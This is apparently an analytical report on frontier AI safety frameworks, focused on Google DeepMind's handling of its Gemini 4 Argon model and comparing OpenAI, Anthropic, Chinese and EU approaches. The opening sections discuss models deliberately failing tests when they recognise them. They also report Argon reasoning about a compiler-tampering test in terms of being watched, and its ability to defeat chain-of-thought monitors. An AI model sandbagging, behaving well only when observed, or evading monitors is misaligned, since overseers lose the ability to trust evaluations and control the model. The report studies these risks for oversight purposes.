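Now suppose the capable version recognises the test half of the time and fails on purpose whenever it does. It will fail 55% of the time overall, so the same result lowers the chance only to about 13% and should reassure the evaluators much less.

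Passing a test is stronger evidence than failing it, because a model can fail on purpose. Argon's 14 passes are therefore fairly good evidence of what it can do in these settings, even if it recognised every one of them as a test. Evaluation awareness casts doubt on low scores, including any future result below the TCL. It also gives some support to the reviewers' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a model that passed only three of eleven situational awareness challenges was less likely to be carefully deceiving its testers.

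Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of a model's propensities, where good behaviour is the reassuring result. Zvi quotes Argon's written reasoning about whether to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Argon chose not to, reasoning that it would otherwise become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper.

Argon didn't tamper with the compiler, which is good, but its stated reason is worrying. The model wrote about how researchers would see it, not about whether tampering was wrong. If that reasoning drove its decision, the model might decide differently when it believed no researcher was watching. However, one passage is weak evidence about a model's general behaviour, and a model can have several reasons but write down only one.

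Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by studying ordinary use, but neither solves it completely. Very realistic tests of sabotage are hard to run safely, and ordinary use contains few situations where a model would gain much by misbehaving.

### How the company managed Argon's risk

Argon passes nearly all of the tests for stealth and situational awareness, so Google DeepMind can no longer dismiss evidence of deception the way it did for the model's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this might affect some users in rare cases, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. For Argon, the company has to show that the model is well behaved, that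 its safeguards would stop it, or some of both.

Version 3.1 requires periodic assessments at the TCL. These can cover the model's propensities, its capabilities and the company's defences, and they must take account of high-risk internal deployments. Google DeepMind doesn't say how often it will do them. A finished model's access can change quickly, even if its abilities change little. If more teams start using Argon, or let it run experiments without asking first, an assessment from a few months earlier may no longer describe the risk. It would make sense to repeat the assessment when the model gets important new access, as well as at regular intervals.

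If the company finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it promises to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For Argon, it built a platform that monitors both the written reasoning and the actions of AI agents and alerts a response team. Zvi reports that the company considers monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques. The company treats these safeguards as a second line of defence, after training the model to behave well.

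Monitoring of this kind works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. In tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the final output. These figures describe the model's normal behavior and don't show what it could do if it had a reason to mislead the monitor.

Argon's reasoning is also readable by default. But according to Zvi, the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This loss of performance provides some protection against complicated sabotage, which would probably require the kind of reasoning that a monitor could read. It provides less protection against simple acts, and the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases suggest that a simple act can cause serious harm if the system is important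 and other controls fail.

This finding is also relevant to the old Level 2, which concerned models that could evade control even under monitoring. It doesn't show that Argon would have reached that level, since defeating one monitor in a test is much easier than escaping a whole system of oversight. But because version 3.1 dropped Level 2, a successor that could defeat the monitoring with no loss of performance would be at the same TCL as Argon, and the framework would not require a stronger response.

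Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning might teach it to write innocent reasoning while behaving just as badly. Google DeepMind says it therefore avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal, although it does use their findings to fix weaknesses in its systems. Zvi thinks such training hasn't weakened monitoring much so far, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons.

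Besides the tests for the TCL, the Argon report contains new assessments of how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's own research, of overall loss-of-control risk and of the model's alignment. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. Some parts are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. This is reassuring for the stealth TCL because a misaligned model would have to get past every person who still checks an experiment or approves a change. The protection is weaker if those people approve nearly everything, and it will shrink as the company automates more of the work.

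The alignment assessment covers specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while missing its purpose), cheating and overreach. Zvi considers Argon relatively well aligned on everyday measures, and the company reports that Argon is less likely than before to push ahead with an impossible task. He objects that the company sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always looks better. Even with fair comparisons, good results here would be stronger evidence against ordinary carelessness than against covert sabotage, which a model would have more reason to hide.

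Google DeepMind's assessment of overall loss-of-control risk has to combine these findings. About three of its roughly eleven pages cover its key assumptions, which is useful because a conclusion about a model at this TCL depends heavily on assumptions that its tests can't fully confirm. It assumes, for example, that the model's written reasoning will stay informative outside tests and that the monitors cover the systems in which the model could do the most damage. A good periodic assessment would include a search for evidence against both assumptions, since either could stop being true while the model's scores stayed the same.

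## How much warning thresholds gave of cyber attack capability

Google DeepMind has a critical capability level (CCL) for cyber attacks but no tracked capability level (TCL). Its only formal warning in this domain is therefore the alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the CCL. How useful that warning is depends on how far below the CCL the company sets the threshold.

### Spacing a warning

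A company has to allow for more than the growth in capability between two assessments. It also needs time to build safeguards after the warning, and its tests may understate what a model can do. The warning therefore has to sit at or below

C − r(D + m) − e

where C is the critical level, r is the monthly growth in capability, D is the number of months between assessments, m is the number of months it takes to build safeguards, and e is the largest error to expect in the measurement.

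The formula covers an unlucky case. A model scores just below the warning threshold, so nobody responds, although its true capability is e points above its score. By the next assessment, D months later, the company's models have gained rD points, and the company gets its warning. The models gain another rm points while the company builds safeguards. If the total is still no higher than C, the safeguards are ready in time.

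If the critical level is 100, capability grows by 4 points a month, assessments are 3 months apart, safeguards take 2 months and the error is 5 points, the warning threshold is 100 − 4 × (3 + 2) − 5 = 75. If growth doubles to 8 points a month, the threshold has to drop to 55. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody measures cyber attack capability on a single 100-point scale.

If scores rise 8 points a month, finishing safeguards a month sooner lets the company set the warning threshold 8 points higher, while cutting the measurement error from 5 points to 3 raises it by only 2. A company that has already built most of its safeguards can therefore use a later warning, which is more likely to indicate real danger.

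The error is hard to estimate. Google DeepMind notes that others may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company does when assessing the model's risk, so the company's evaluations need to be conservative.

If the company left the warning at 55 and growth was really 4 points a month, it would get its warning more than eleven months before the CCL instead of about six, and would probably review one or two extra models that posed no near-term danger. Each review takes up cyber specialists' time and may delay a release. Safeguards added too early also hinder people who defend computer systems, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. After several false alarms, staff may treat the next warning as routine.

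A warning that comes too late is usually worse than one that comes too early. The company can still avoid enabling an attack by holding the model back until the safeguards are ready, but by then the model is finished and the pressure to release it is strongest.

### Fixed intervals and adjustable buffers

Version 1.0 of the framework, from 2024, set a goal of running new tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Under the compute rule, if the company scales up its models twice as fast, the tests come twice as often. This keeps r × D roughly constant in the formula, so the company doesn't have to lower the warning threshold when progress speeds up.

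That only works if effective compute is a good guide to cyber capability, but the same increase in compute may improve one skill a little and another a lot. The three-month rule does not adjust itself in this way, since three months of fine-tuning can achieve much more in one year than in another.

Google DeepMind also left the time needed to prepare safeguards out of the version 1.0 buffer. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could pause deployment or development. A pause in development makes m much less important, because capability stops growing while the company finishes the safeguards.

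Version 3.1 has neither the fixed intervals nor the hold. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds. The buffer now has to leave time for building safeguards, unless the company is willing to delay a release.

An adjustable buffer is better in principle, because the company can respond to measured progress in cyber attacks rather than to a general figure for compute. But the company has to notice when growth speeds up. In the example, suppose the growth rate doubles just after an assessment, while the warning is still at 75. A model that scored just under 75, with a true level of 80, would reach 104 in three months. It would pass the CCL unnoticed between two assessments that the company had spaced correctly for the old rate.

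It could guard against this by assuming faster growth than it has seen so far, but that would cause more false alarms. The old rule was also easier for outsiders to check, because anyone with a rough idea of Google's training runs could work out when the next tests were due. Version 3.1 leaves the timing of any extra tests to the company's judgement.

### How the company tests cyber capability

To assess Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. It divided each attack into seven phases, asked one or two experts per attack what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of the work AI could foreseeably automate.

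Costs matter because a model can be very good at one part of an attack and still make little difference to the whole. If one phase accounts for 70% of the cost and a model halves the cost of everything else, the attack still costs 85% as much as before. The company therefore tests the skills that high-impact attacks depend on: gathering information, building specialised software, using existing tools and avoiding detection.

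The company and an outside partner wrote 50 challenges covering these skills. The 12 hardest are at the level of an experienced professional, and each tests one difficult task on its own. The company expected these to become too easy, so it worked with the same partner on a second set, in which the model must complete several stages of a simulated attack in a row. The score in both sets is the number of challenges the model solves. Cybersecurity experts then review the results and judge whether the model has reached the CCL.

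The company gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. More attempts make success more likely, so two models' scores are only comparable if both models had a similar number of attempts.

### From 2.5 Pro to Argon

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 single-task challenges but none of the 12 hard ones. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it too. Google DeepMind confirmed that neither had reached the critical capability level (CCL).

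In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges and again reached the alert threshold. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but the company's experts thought it could probably have solved both properly and counted them as solved as a precaution. The model completed none of the 13 new simulated attacks from start to finish, which the company took as confirmation that it was still below the CCL. Outside testers found that it was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but had more trouble completing hard ones.

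The February 2026 assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro is less informative. *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, quotes the relevant clause of the model card. Google did additional cyber testing because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. It found that the newer model was more capable and had also reached the threshold, but remained below the CCL. The clause gives no score, so readers can't tell how many of the simulated attacks the model solved.

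Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the same threshold in August 2026. In October, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had solved all 12 simulated end-to-end attacks, compared with five for the previous generation. The company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

| Model and date | Hard single-task challenges | Simulated end-to-end attacks | Company's conclusion on the cyber CCL |
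|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | 6 of 12 | — | Not reached, but alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Not reached, but alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | No score in the quoted clause | No score in the quoted clause | Not reached, but alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | — | 12 of 12 | Google DeepMind could not rule it out |

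The company appears to have changed the set of simulated attacks between the two assessments, since the totals were 13 and 12. The scores may therefore not be strictly comparable, but the direction of change is clear.

The rise from none to all looks more sudden than the underlying improvement probably was. In a simulated attack with five stages, a model with a 50% chance of passing each stage completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, while one with a 90% chance completes it 59% of the time. The success rate rises almost twentyfold even though the chance of passing each stage less than doubles. A count of completed attacks therefore tends to stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

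This makes r hard to estimate. In November 2025, the older set of tests was nearly too easy for Gemini 3 Pro and the newer set was too hard. The company knew that the model was between the alert threshold and the CCL, but neither score showed clearly where. Counting the stages a model completed, as well as whole attacks, would have shown progress earlier.

Argon's score has the opposite limitation. A model that solves every challenge might be barely good enough to do so or far better than it needs to be. A perfect score also doesn't prove that Argon has reached the CCL, which requires additional expected harm at severe scale. Defenders at a real organisation may notice an intruder and respond in ways that a simulation doesn't reproduce. But the company used failure on the simulated attacks to show that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL, and it can't make that argument about Argon.

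### Almost 17 months of warning

The alert threshold gave almost 17 months of warning, counting from 9 May 2025, when Google last updated the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), to 30 September 2026, when it first released Argon to selected users. Counting from the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in late March 2025, adds more than a month.

In the illustrative calculation, a warning at 75 came about six months before the critical capability level (CCL). The actual warning came nearly three times as far ahead, so it would be wrong to say that Google DeepMind set its cyber alert threshold too high.

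Estimates from outside the company support this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. It found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

When capability doubles at regular intervals, the warning threshold has to be set at a fraction of the critical level rather than a fixed distance below it. Allowing a total of five months for the next assessment and the safeguards, that fraction is 2^(−5/8), or about 65%, if capability doubles every eight months. If it doubled every four months, the fraction would be about 42%. Allowing for measurement error would lower both figures.

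Capability that doubles every eight months grows slightly more than fourfold in 17 months. If cyber capability grew at that pace and Argon is roughly at the CCL, Gemini 2.5 Pro had less than a quarter of the critical capability when it triggered the alert, far below the 65% that the calculation allows. If capability doubled every four months, the model had only about 5%. The comparison is crude because the institute doesn't use Google's tests and nobody knows exactly where Argon stands relative to the CCL, but only a very large error would make the warning late.

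Because models reached the threshold so early, it gave no new warning as the danger drew near. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached it, so it couldn't distinguish a model that came 17 months before Argon from one that came seven months before. A second, higher threshold would have helped. For example, the company could have decided in November 2025 that solving any three of the simulated attacks would trigger a new review. The previous generation's score of five would then have given a new warning while Argon was presumably still in development.

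Another warning came from a different company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on challenges similar to Google's single-task ones and significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. It called the model a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. This result is good evidence that r has risen across the industry, though it doesn't show what the next Gemini model will be able to do.

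### What the company did with the time

Google DeepMind hasn't published its response plans for the cyber alerts as separate documents, so readers have to piece together what the plans contain from its model reports.

For Gemini 3 Pro, the company kept its existing cyber safeguards as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk, but it gave no figure for the reduction. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did additional testing and again kept its safeguards. The harder set of simulated attacks was at least as valuable as the safeguards or the extra testing, because it later showed how far Argon's capabilities had advanced. But the company built that set because it expected better models, and doesn't describe it as part of a response plan.

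None of these accounts includes a deadline or identifies the safeguards that had to be ready before a model reached the CCL, so outsiders can't estimate m or tell whether the company used the 17 months well.

More is known about the measures for Argon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google was strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse before the broad release, and internal and external red teams had tested them. Google's monitors can stop the model when needed. Google DeepMind also assessed how much cyber misuse its safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks.

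Google released the model in stages. Trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program got it first, without cyber guardrails, and Google's internal teams got the same version. Paid API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were next, ahead of other developers, businesses and consumers. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, nearly two weeks after the first defenders got access.

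At the first release, after almost 17 months of warning, Google was still adjusting its guardrails with feedback from early testers. A company can build monitoring systems and write rules about misuse before a model exists, but it needs the model to find out which harmful requests the model will answer and which harmless ones it will refuse. So part of m always comes after the model exists, however early the warning is.

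A staged release gives the company more time to prepare safeguards against public misuse, because they only have to be ready before the public gets the model, which may be weeks after it is finished. Staging helps less against theft, since a stolen copy would be dangerous from the day the model was finished. For the cyber CCL, Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for the weights. It concedes that well-resourced states might want such a model, but argues that the burden of heavier security is unjustified given automated defence and society's adaptation after a theft.

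That argument depends on defenders using the technology quickly, and the staged release is meant to help them do so. Google reported that Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, which earlier frontier models had missed. But Help Net Security points out that Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had fixed it. A head start protects hospitals only once they have installed the fix. Google also set no minimum length for the head start. Its announcement, quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, promised wider access "as soon as possible".

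The company used the same approach for its next model about a month later. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that some cyber defenders would get Gemini 4 Carbon first and other trusted partners would gradually follow. Without guardrails, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software, 54.8% on judging whether attackers could exploit a flaw, and 71.0% on fixing flaws. These scores don't show where the model stands relative to the CCL. The short gap between the two launches shows that there may be little time to learn from one staged release before the next begins.

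### What a cyber TCL would have added

A cyber TCL probably wouldn't have given better notice of the CCL. The alert threshold had already given plenty of notice, and the company lacked a finer measure of the distance left to the CCL. A TCL would instead have addressed the harm that models could contribute to before reaching the CCL.

An obvious candidate for a cyber TCL is the dropped level for attacks on organisations with limited security, which version 1.0 called cyber autonomy. Google DeepMind expected automation to let attackers carry out such attacks at scale. If a model made 1,000 extra attacks possible in a year and each cost its victim $200,000, the total loss would be $200 million, although no single attack would look severe. A limit on total losses would therefore suit a cyber TCL better than the CBRN TCL's definition, which refers to attacks of a certain size.

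If version 3.1 had included a level like this, Google DeepMind would have had to test Gemini 3.7 Flash against it in August 2026. If the model had reached it, the company would have needed to find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. The model had updated cyber safeguards anyway, so the immediate effect on users might have been small. But someone would have had to decide whether those safeguards were good enough against attacks on small businesses and local hospitals, and reviewers could later have checked that decision against what happened.

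The main argument against a cyber TCL is that too many models might reach it. Any model that programs well can help with some attacks, and that help is measured against a world without generative AI. If every new Gemini model were at the TCL, the level would no longer separate riskier models from safer ones, and each release would need another round of paperwork. Strict safeguards at this level would also affect many legitimate users, because far more people have good reasons to ask about software flaws than about dangerous pathogens.

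These are good reasons to keep the duties at a cyber TCL light, but weaker reasons to have no TCL, because a risk remains even when many models pose it. OpenAI's models moved from its High to its Critical cyber level during 2026, which shows that a developer can operate two levels in this domain.

A cyber TCL would also need a clearer boundary between significant and severe harm than the CBRN TCL has. The GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the CBRN TCL on this point. The boundary should be easier to draw for cyber attacks because much of their damage is financial. Google DeepMind could choose a range of annual losses and revise it as insurers and governments collect better data.

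The cyber domain also has no level above the CCL. The company can't rule out that Argon has reached the CCL, so the alert threshold can no longer provide early warning, however capable Carbon and its successors become. In 2024, version 1.0 listed higher CCLs as a possible future addition, especially for when models came close to breaching the existing ones. That condition now appears to hold for cyber attacks. Adding a higher level with its own alert threshold would restore early warning in this domain.

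### The same gap for harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour also has a CCL and alert thresholds but no TCL. The company calls the CCL exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran a study with 610 participants in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The researchers compared how much participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

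Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and neither came near an alert threshold. In a separate test with simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than its predecessor, but the company saw no evidence that this made the model more effective.

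These results fall in the range that a TCL would cover. The models are measurably more persuasive than printed arguments, but far from the level that Google DeepMind associates with severe harm. Whether they could do significant harm depends largely on scale. A chatbot that changed the decision of one user in 200 would affect 50,000 people out of 10 million users, which could matter in a close election.

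A manipulation TCL would be hard to define well because the company still considers the CCL exploratory. The company would have to decide which topics count, how long a change of opinion must last and how to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Its October 2026 report on Argon has about eleven pages on the assessment against the manipulation CCL and about two on cyber. The summary that Zvi quotes doesn't include manipulation among the levels the company couldn't rule out. Because manipulation has no TCL, the assessment didn't have to establish whether Argon could manipulate people well enough to cause significant harm.

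## Intermediate levels in other developers' frameworks and in EU rules

Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels (TCLs) mark harm that is significant but not severe. Other developers also have a level below their highest, but that lower level often still concerns severe harm. OpenAI's High level, for example, is closer to a critical capability level (CCL) than to a TCL.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

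In its first framework, a beta version from 2023, OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical and scored models before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. It would also tighten protection of a model's weights if the model scored high or critical before safeguards.

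Suppose a model scored high for biological weapons because it could coach a novice. OpenAI could release it if training it to refuse lowered the score to medium. Lowering the score further, to low, would not have affected release, because the rule allowed release at either score.

OpenAI dropped both of these levels from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying they had played no operational part in its work. In its announcement, OpenAI described the remaining two, High and Critical, as clear thresholds tied to specific commitments.

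Google DeepMind added a lower level a year after OpenAI removed two. The decisions are easy to reconcile because OpenAI's medium level required nothing that low didn't, while a TCL requires Google DeepMind to assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. Before OpenAI's change, outsiders could tell that a model was becoming more dangerous when it moved from low to medium. Now they can't distinguish between models below High unless OpenAI publishes more detailed results.

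The second version also stopped combining capability and safeguards in one score. High and Critical describe what a model can do without safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind separates inherent risk from residual risk in the same way.

OpenAI defines High as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent.

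| Risk area | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction |
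| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In all three areas, OpenAI's rule at the Critical level is to stop developing the model further until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This adds a limit on development to the rules at the High level, which mostly restrict how the company releases a model.

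OpenAI's framework has no counterpart to a TCL because both of its levels concern severe harm. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its other safety work covers many smaller harms and that it set the bar high to give the worst risks the most attention. But its framework, like version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, doesn't require anyone to approve the remaining risk of a smaller attack.

Together, the two companies' levels for biological weapons would form a three-step scale. A TCL would cover significant harm, the CCL or High would cover severe harm from known weapons, and Critical would cover new weapons that could kill millions. Neither company has all three steps. Google DeepMind came closer to having the top step in 2024, when version 1.0 of its framework included a separate level for helping experts develop novel threats.

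High works differently for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI calls it a milestone suggesting that AI may be starting to speed up its own development. The company wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by then, because it will need them at Critical. A model at this level therefore matters mainly as an early warning of what may follow.

OpenAI also uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that the company chooses in advance. If a model reaches one, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model is at High or Critical, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. Unlike Google DeepMind's alert threshold, an indicative threshold signals that the present model may already have reached a level. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold,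 but it hasn't defined a marker for that.

OpenAI sets stricter conditions than Google DeepMind for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own only if it concludes that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If both companies in the earlier example had followed this rule, the one whose model helped 60 attackers could not have cited the one whose model helped 50 as a reason to relax further. The rule would still allow a first relaxation, which could be large if the rival's safeguards were weak.

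### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* records the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. OpenAI applied that level as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations.

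High therefore came roughly seven months before Critical. Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold gave almost 17 months' notice but had less effect on releases. OpenAI requires safeguards it considers sufficient before each external release of a model at High, so its rule offered some protection during those seven months even if nobody used the time to prepare for Critical.

The speed of Astra's release matters because OpenAI's April 2025 text sets no safeguard standard for the top level, Critical. Under that text, OpenAI could continue developing a Critical model only once it had specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this gap, and OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical. According to Axios, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.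 That may be a good safeguard, but if OpenAI leaves the Critical standard unfinished, it may end up writing it for a model it already wants to release.

### Tracked Categories are risk areas

OpenAI uses the word "tracked" for risk areas, not capability levels. It tests its models in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The closest equivalent at Google DeepMind is a domain, such as CBRN weapons, rather than a TCL.

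A risk must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category in OpenAI's framework. There must be a plausible route to harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria, while Google DeepMind kept an exploratory CCL for manipulation.

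OpenAI puts risks that may become severe but don't yet meet all the criteria into Research Categories. One of these, Undermining Safeguards, covers a model's ability and tendency to deceive its overseers or sabotage their controls. It overlaps considerably with Google DeepMind's stealth TCL but has no level of its own. If OpenAI finds this ability in a model that is at High or Critical in another area, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would withstand the ability. It would have no such duty for a model that was very good at deception but below High in every other area, whereas Google DeepMind would have to approve the remaining risk at the TCL.

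Another of OpenAI's Research Categories covers nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This raises the question of how much of Google DeepMind's confidence that Argon was below the CBRN TCL for these weapons came from testing the model, and how much from the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material.

### Anthropic's checkpoint and its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

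Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 set a purer early-warning level, a checkpoint for autonomy at the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint wasn't necessarily dangerous, but it might be on the way to automating AI research, so Anthropic would test more closely for that ability. Anthropic also aimed to have stronger security for the model's weights in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

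The checkpoint was easier to assess than most capability levels, because testers can give a model tasks of known length and see how many it completes. Its connection to the eventual danger was less certain, since a model might be good at well-defined programming tasks but poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports. According to Semafor, it also dropped its promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind had removed a similar provision from its own framework in 2025. These changes affect how useful warning levels are, because a warning helps most if the company is willing to wait when its safeguards aren't ready.

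Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In a system card from September 2026, the company placed a model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

The difference between them resembles the one between OpenAI's High and Critical. It is easier to apply than Google DeepMind's distinction between significant and severe harm, because experts can usually agree on whether a weapon is already known, though they still have to judge how much a model helps. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the company concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2 and so remained at the lower threshold.

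Although CB-1 is below CB-2, a model at CB-1 would probably be nearer to Google DeepMind's CBRN CCL than to its TCL, because even known biological weapons can cause a catastrophe. Pairing the two companies' lower levels and their higher levels would therefore understate the risk from an Anthropic model at CB-1.

### Yellow and red lines in China

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early-warning indicators and "red lines" as thresholds that a model must not cross. The laboratory applied it to recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025).

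The lines divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. Although the yellow line is called a warning, crossing it also changes what the developer may do with the present model.

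To place a model, the laboratory considers the setting it would be used in, the source of the threat and the capability that would enable the harm. The setting and the source of the threat could matter as much as the capability. A model that can write malicious software is more dangerous if it also has internet access and can run what it writes.

The laboratory assessed seven areas and found no model above a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Only some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for strategic deception and self-replication. The models tested were from mid-2025, and the cyber result in particular would be a poor guide to models from autumn 2026.

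The persuasion result shows how hard it is to compare warnings across frameworks. Four months later, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was not near its alert threshold for manipulation. The two findings are compatible because the models and tests were different and each organisation chose how early it wanted a warning. But a reader who knew only that one model was "yellow" and the other was below an "alert threshold" couldn't tell which was more persuasive.

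### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that developers can voluntarily follow to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general-purpose models. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting said they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Google has signed the Code.

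Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must

- refer to what the model can do, though they may also take account of its propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures
- be measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

A signatory may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks the Code names: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. These closely match Google DeepMind's four domains.

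The Code doesn't specify how high the tiers must be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk they accept but must set the tiers in advance. A tier could therefore mark significant harm, as a TCL does, or just an intermediate point before more serious harm.

Measure 1.1 also requires the company to outline the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier, and to estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. If Google had published such an estimate for biological weapons in August 2026, people outside the company might have been less surprised by the Argon report two months later.

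#### How the safety margin works

The company must also leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that fail or that people bypass.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a tier begins where a model adds ten percentage points to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous biological task. In a trial, a new model adds seven. Earlier trials have understated this kind of gain by up to two points, and the company expects further training to add another two before its next assessment. The total is eleven, so the company should plan as if the model had reached the tier. (The Code doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and a company could allow for the same uncertainties with a written judgement.)

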